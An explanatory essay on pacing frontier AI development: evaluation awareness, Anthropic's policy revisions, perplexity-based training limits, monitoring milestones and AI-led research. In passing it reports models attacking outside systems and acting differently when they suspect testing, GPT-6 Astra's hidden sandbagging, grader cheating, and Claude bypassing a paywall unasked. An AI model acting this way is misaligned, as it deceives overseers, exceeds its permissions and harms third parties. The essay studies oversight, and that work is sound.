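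In the replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A made-up example shows why the second explanation is worrying. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, testers will see attacks in 0.8 × 30% = 24% of runs. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 70% of runs, they will see attacks in only 0.3 × 30% = 9%. The successor would seem much safer in testing even though its behaviour outside the laboratory was the same.

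Tests can also exaggerate the danger if a model becomes more willing to attack when it suspects it is being tested, as Mythos 5's stated reasoning would suggest. So developers need to know both how often models suspect a test and how that suspicion changes their behaviour.

Anthropic has published figures on how common it is. An investigating agent with interpretability tools reads each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10:

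| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic produced such an estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The 43% does not mean that 43% of the tests were useless, since the choice that awareness affected may have been a minor one.

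The danger in testing for capability thresholds is that a model may sandbag, or deliberately hide its abilities. AISI's replay tested conduct, so it provides little evidence about whether models do this. OpenAI's difficulty detecting sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra is more direct evidence, though researchers had mostly told Astra to avoid detection, which a developer wouldn't normally do in a safety test.

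### How much time the tests leave

During AISI's July test, which was meant to find out what Mythos 5 could do before somebody misused it, an agent attacked a real project. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, which makes such accidents less likely but also makes the tests less like real use.

Testing before release can also come too late if staff already use the model. Anthropic promises that if it determines a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. The model may be doing research for Anthropic during those 30 days. Sabotage would be easiest during internal use, because the model could influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

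Outside reviewers get little time before decisions. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum period for outside testing before a release. It requires an external review of a risk report only when a model has passed the automated research threshold and the published report omits information that matters to the overall risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. When a review is required, Anthropic gives reviewers the unredacted report and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before its board considers the report, but does not yet require this.

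Reviews of risk reports can fall behind model releases. Anthropic published its February risk report on the 24th, and METR (2026) published its review 73 days later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had already given some customers Mythos Preview, a more capable model than the one METR was reviewing. METR had volunteered criticism that a company could use for its next report, but its verdict could not have delayed the model under review.

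Whether safeguards arrive in time depends on how fast models improve. Let *D* be the distance in capability between the first warning and the threshold, and *v* the speed of improvement. The safeguards are ready in time only if

D / v > time to test + time to build the safeguards

Suppose models used to take 24 months to cover this distance, and that testing takes 4 months and building the safeguards takes another 10. The company would have 10 months to spare. If progress became 90% faster, models would cover the distance in 12.6 months, and the safeguards would be about six weeks late.

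The 90% figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose index of model capabilities began rising about that much faster in April 2024. Its data end in December 2025, before the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. The other quantities are harder to estimate. Anthropic activated its stronger weapons safeguards 20 months after publishing its first policy, but it may not have needed all that time to build them.

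In its first policy, Anthropic tried to guarantee a sixfold margin of scaling between the models it had tested and a danger threshold. In October 2024, it replaced the margin with a general requirement to estimate how further development would affect capabilities, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin.

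The weapons safeguards are the best evidence that a company can act in time. Anthropic put them in place while it was still unsure whether it needed them, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But requiring a safeguard does not ensure that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's classifiers had a gap that it failed to notice for 11 months, and it raises the company's estimate of the risk during that period. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the gap.

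### What Anthropic changed about stopping

In 2023 Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

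The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, a far more ordinary situation in a competitive industry. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding.

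Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards as a commitment but made stronger ones, such as security that could stop governments from stealing a model's weights, recommendations.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. An April revision clarified that it may also choose to pause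 at other times. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must also approve it.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others that the danger had arrived, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. One of these was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined such requirements so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

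The argument for giving up the promise to pause is that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before finding out what the company would have lost by keeping it, or whether a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down.

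Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report describing a serious risk while justifying a release will alarm people less. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the reason. Still, they came to view the revision more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more hostile commentary, also welcomes the honesty but concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

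Williams and Freund give another reason to favour the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop if it admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive to find that none had. Weaker consequences should make candour easier, but they also make a candid answer less useful for slowing development. Some of the old incentive also remains, because crossing the research threshold can still trigger outside review and the two promises to delay.

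Those promises might not cause much delay even if Anthropic keeps them. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead lasts only while it has a significant lead. By CA23's estimate of that lead, the delay would be less than a month.

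## Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Capability tests have become hard to interpret, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed basing limits on a much simpler measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, which a developer can calculate without giving the model a task. Two months earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had written that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards existed. Such standards could be based on the score he proposed.

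### What the score measures

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and do the same for every other token in the text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

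loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, so the loss is 1.00 and the perplexity is about 2.7. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.34 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.76 and a perplexity of 2.14. This model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.14 equally likely tokens.

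OpenAI calculates the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The 0.76 figure probably belongs to the GPT-6.2 generation. The chart ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced one of the mathematical results.

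| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Where OpenAI's models stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | No published model; Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a network to compress a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because the better a computer predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits per token. A loss of 0.99 is 1.43 bits and a loss of 0.76 is 1.10, so the model with the lower loss could store the same code in 23% less space.

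Limits based on a model's prediction loss avoid some of the problems with capability tests. The loss has no maximum score that models have nearly reached, although it can't fall below a certain level because part of any text is unpredictable. Sandbagging is probably less of a concern because the model has no task to fail on purpose. Developers can also calculate the loss repeatedly during training, so they could see a limit approaching and stop before crossing it.

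But a single average can hide large differences between kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Paloma* that the text used for such scores mixes many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that scores a model on each of 546 kinds. A model could improve greatly at predicting code and hardly at all at predicting medical advice, and OpenAI's score would capture only the improvement on code.

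### Pachocki's limits, and Altman and Brockman's

Pachocki's essay makes two requests, in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full. The first is for developers to have shared norms for evaluating models with a loss of about 0.68–0.70, and for having experts attack their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model. Pachocki doesn't know what these models will be able to do, and says that developers may not be testing for it. He also expects them to recognise tests more often, and current methods of checking alignment to work less well on them.

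Pachocki's second request is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The industry would then set further limits in the same way. He does not propose 0.68–0.70 as the first limit, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit would be or when it would start.

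Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in their essay on keeping people in control. The essay's first threshold also depends on monitoring. Constantin reported that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Their limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

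Perplexity is poorly suited to comparing a model with an engineer. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code measures how well the model predicts the next token, but an engineer's job is mainly to decide what the code should do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Companies could therefore agree on a loss limit without knowing which capabilities they were giving up. Under Pachocki's approach, that ignorance is at least a reason for caution, because his limit would apply before anyone knew which capabilities lay beyond it.

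Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to continue building smarter AI, and they credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so the details missing from their proposal matter. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's specifies a number, a checker, a penalty or a test for whether a company has reached the milestone, so a company could endorse both essays without changing its plans for the next training run. Altman linked the proposal to a White House accord in which companies had agreed to establish safety standards, but an agreement to write standards doesn't supply any of the missing details.

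OpenAI could have set a limit for itself when it published the scores. Altman and Brockman want a shared rule because they think cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. That is a reasonable argument against acting alone for years, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't even propose a starting number to other companies.

### The steeper curve

If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its recent rate, its models would soon reach a limit set slightly below today's loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's internal model. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to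 the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

At the faster rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, it would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 and 3.6 years to reach 0.68. The monitoring research that Pachocki wants might be finished in that time, but it would have to go very quickly to be finished in about six months.

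The faster rate is based on less than a year of releases from one company, and gw offers a less alarming explanation for it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and used computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, the average over the whole period may be a better guide to the future than either the slower or the faster rate. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years is roughly 0.06 a year, which would bring a model from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in 12–16 months.

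The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out code (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A small sample probably can't produce the bend by itself, because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would tend to lower all the scores together.

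Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate GPT-4o's improvement, making the earlier slope too shallow and the ratio of seven too high. The change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

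Ord objects more specifically that OpenAI measures loss on code, while newer models train with more emphasis on code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it has improved little at anything else. Raschka welcomes the chart as evidence that pretraining still works, but he gives this worry some support by listing the amount of code in the training mix among the things companies adjust to get gains.

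Ivanov tested part of the objection on 19 open reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He scored each one's base model, the network as it stands after pretraining, on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the scores correlated strongly across the three. That makes perplexity on code more credible as a general measure. But none of the models came from OpenAI, and the test can't show whether OpenAI changed its training mix in early 2026. The company could answer Ord fairly easily by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against the computing power used for training, which would help distinguish gw's explanation from a real acceleration in research.

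### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks: loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

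The clearest evidence for the first drawback comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss near 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that they scored 127 and 142.5 points on Anthropic's internal capability index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this index as a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Frontier scores on Epoch's own index rise by 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are similar, the 15.5-point gap equals about 11 months of progress, none of which would have counted toward a limit on loss.

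Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, written reasoning and computing power per answer. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions.

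Ivanov provides the best available estimate of how much a limit on loss would slow development. Among his open models, those with the same loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, while the best open models gained 13.3. The first figure is 52% of the second, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure this result carries over to the leading companies. If it does, a complete freeze on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, so that a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to work that remained legal. But even a modest slowdown might be useful if monitoring improved in the meantime.

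The second drawback is gaming. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. If it reduced the probability of every correct token by a tenth and spread the difference over all the other tokens, the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A forbidden loss of 0.68 would become an apparently safe 0.785. The model would still rank the likely tokens in the same order, and the company could undo the change whenever it used the model. At the rate METR calculated, this would conceal about eight months of progress. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite if the test contains a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

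An inspector with access to the model would probably notice tricks this crude. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, though he accepts that a company could trivially game it by sabotaging the score on a particular dataset. So the seriousness of this drawback depends on who does the checking, which OpenAI did not specify.

Loss per token can be misleading even if no company cheats, because models divide text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Two models could predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 988, but if one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token would be 0.76 and 0.58. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove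 the discrepancy, and OpenAI staff responded to Davidmanheim's criticism by saying that such an adjustment was not difficult.

The different test sets are a bigger obstacle. Each company scores its models on its own private code, which Kaplan says makes the scales incomparable. Ivanov's work suggests a remedy. He scored all 19 of his models on the same data, which dated from after their training data ended. An outside body could do this for frontier models with fresh, secret text. It would have to keep the difficulty constant as it replaced old text, since a change in difficulty might change a model's score.

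Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that can't be compared between companies, since he cares most about how each company's loss changes from one model to the next. Such scores would be enough to detect an acceleration inside a company. They might also support a rule about speed, such as a maximum fall in loss per year, although the same fall could represent more progress at one company than at another. They would not support Pachocki's proposal to set the same fixed limit for every company.

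The third drawback Kaplan describes is that a company forbidden to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". During reinforcement learning, models can learn to cheat their grader, and GPT-6 Astra gained more control over its written reasoning.

But better pretraining can also make oversight harder. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with a lower loss can consistently do more work without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. A cap on loss could therefore slow the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, but the extra reinforcement learning could make the remaining text less trustworthy. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its computations through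 the same layers repeatedly, and draganover says that designs like this can further increase how much a model does without written reasoning.

Kaplan instead proposes combining loss with a published capability index that reflects later training, and with reports from evaluators embedded in the companies. His stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so a score for the finished base model isn't enough for him. An embedded evaluator could see how much of the research AI was doing and whether people were checking it. But an automatic stop is harder to base on an evaluator's judgement than on a number.

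Other critics would regulate computing power. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on compute, followed by mandatory delays before companies use new models. He argues that a limit on finished models lets a company keep accumulating better algorithms. The company could then use them all at once when the limit was lifted, or China could steal them. This is a strong objection to Pachocki's plan, because a pause that ends in a sudden jump would give monitors less time than steady progress would.

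Compute caps on single training runs would also miss improvements from better algorithms, which lower the loss without using more compute. A limit on loss would catch these improvements. Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap on all of a company's research compute would be more effective than a cap on single runs, because new algorithms need experiments and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

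### Whether anyone can state a monitoring milestone

All the measures discussed so far concern when development should stop. Pachocki's proposal also needs a condition for starting again, and his example is too vague to serve as one. A company could meet it by developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors that worked worse than the original, so the milestone would have to describe what the monitor achieves. The table gives one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

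| What the milestone must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The misconduct | Sandbagging, sabotage of research, and attacks on outside systems |
| The pass mark | The monitor catches 95% of each kind and flags at most 0.1% of honest work |
| The opponent | A model that knows about the monitor, has instructions to evade it, and has practised |
| The model under test | The most capable fully trained model below the limit |
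| The examiner | Outsiders who write the cases and keep them secret |
| The expiry | A new test after any major change in the model's design or training |
| The consequence | No training past the limit until the examiner confirms a pass |

The pass mark is the easiest part to settle. If a monitor catches all of 59 independent planted cases, the examiner can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like them. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, it must catch all of 299 cases, and for 99.9%, all of about 3,000. Rewording one scenario 300 times would not produce 300 independent cases, because a monitor that caught the first version would probably catch the rest. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a million tasks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which a company could manage.

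Choosing the model to test is harder. The milestone is supposed to show that people can monitor models beyond the limit, but no such model exists while companies respect the limit. Examiners could test a series of models with steadily lower loss and see whether the monitor's performance declines as the models approach the limit. draganover wants every frontier company to publish how its models' loss relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has. Those figures would help examiners extrapolate beyond the limit, but a new network design might break the relationship just when examiners are relying on it.

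A company could reduce this risk by making each step small. It might lower the loss by 0.02, complete the model's training in isolation, repeat the test, and continue only if the monitor passed. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would take four steps. If each examination took two months, the examinations alone would take eight months, while the whole reduction would take about six months at METR's faster rate. Monitoring would then limit the pace of development, and the company could calculate the delay in advance.

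Even a perfect score would not cover kinds of misconduct that the examiners hadn't thought to plant. Stein-Perlman goes further and says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He is probably right if the milestone has to establish safety in general. A narrower milestone could still be useful, particularly for sandbagging, which undermines capability tests.

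Companies could write that narrower milestone now, since OpenAI has already run a similar test. A company whose monitor did as badly as OpenAI's did on Astra's hidden sandbagging would miss a threshold of 95%, or even 50%. It would then have to keep its loss at the same level until its monitors improved.

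## AI research done by AI, and how much of it people can check

Building better monitors requires research, and AI does a growing share of the research at frontier companies. If a company's staff can't follow that work, they might not know whether a new monitor works well or whether the company's next model will be harder to oversee than the last.

### Where human review runs short first

The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper, given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

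The company's own code has grown just as quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The result also assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

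Suppose an engineer used to merge one change a day, and a colleague spent an hour reading it. If the engineer now merges eight a day, the colleague can either spend seven and a half minutes on each or read them all as carefully as before, which would take a whole working day. If AI writes longer code than people do, Kwa's estimate overstates the research gain, but the colleague still has to read the extra lines.

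Outside customers may refuse agents they can't check, but an AI company that uses its newest model for research benefits immediately, and each month it saves puts it a month further ahead of competitors. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress raises the stakes of individual decisions, because developing another model could increase capability much more than it does today. Demand for review would then rise while each piece of work received less of it.

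Mistakes in this work can also outlast the agent that made them, because the training code and safety tests it writes carry over to the next model.

### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic proposed three measurements for other frontier companies to adopt and published a snapshot of its own. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

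The first measurement separates work that AI leads from work on which it collaborates. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The other 74% may include work on which Claude collaborates with people.

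The 26% figure for research led by Claude does not measure how important that research was. One decision about how to train the next model may matter more than a hundred routine experiments. METR later found that AI could not yet do highly significant work entirely by itself in the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. The 26% therefore probably includes little of the work that matters most. The figure also does not show whether anybody checked the results, or how closely.

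The second measurement concerns Anthropic's ability to see what agents do on its systems and to intervene. This is harder than watching a single agent, because an agent may pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents, and a reviewer has to connect a sub-agent's action to the original request. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the measurement reflects oversight capacity more than oversight achieved, because a person with every log and a working stop button may still not recognise a reason to press it.

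One incident at Anthropic shows the kind of action such oversight has to catch. During an internal statistics project, Claude requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude reached no individual voter records. A reviewer who didn't know the site charged a fee might mistake each step for ordinary data collection.

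The third measurement is the division of compute, which shows where a company is putting its effort. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and thinks it could be important in a future pacing agreement. Inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than ideas, but assigning the hours to a purpose is harder than counting them. Training a model to stop cheating its grader makes the model both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably record the same run as safety or capability work. The division of compute is also a poor measure of safety research that mainly needs skilled people.

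Anthropic defined and counted all three figures itself. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor them, and it expects them to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Until other companies publish comparable figures, the 26% is mainly useful as a baseline for Anthropic's own trend. The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. He extrapolated a long way from a short series of data, and the hardest work to automate may come last.

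### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that a staff survey about AI's usefulness had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could distort the answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its next assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

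Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. It included unreleased models by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. These models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a sceptic could say this if only public models were counted.

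| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast did AECI scores rise after October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| What if METR had analysed the scores differently? | 1.1–2.9 times |
| What if the analysis includes models from all developers? | 1.4 times |
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice the old rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
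| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models, and that METR found most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Not all members of the team agreed with the main conclusion. The claim that Anthropic has sped up is safer than any estimate of how much.

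METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. On a simple reading of the 80%, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

Anthropic's faster progress may instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited OpenAI a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025. This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR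 includes other developers. It less clearly explains why the faster pace has continued. METR attributes the continued pace mostly to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't compare the two explanations properly.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments, and a simple model gives them equal weight:

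speed of software progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying labour by about ten.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since people are poor judges of their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users earlier in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but raising the value of their work by only 1.4–2 times. If Cotra's tenfold figure is about right, the speed-up formula implies that the work AI has not accelerated, including human review, took at most a tenth of researchers' time before the speed-up. Either people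 never spent long on review, or they have handed some of it over or stopped doing it.

The estimate also affects Anthropic's rules, which attach consequences to a doubling in the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic's filing for its share sale said the company "may imminently meet"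 its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

### What an embedded evaluator can establish

Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, but a reader would have assumed a figure further below 2. METR could report the actual figure, 1.97, only because it had read the private report. An evaluator with access can also test a company's defences. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

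METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic decided what the public could read. The report states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The report adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

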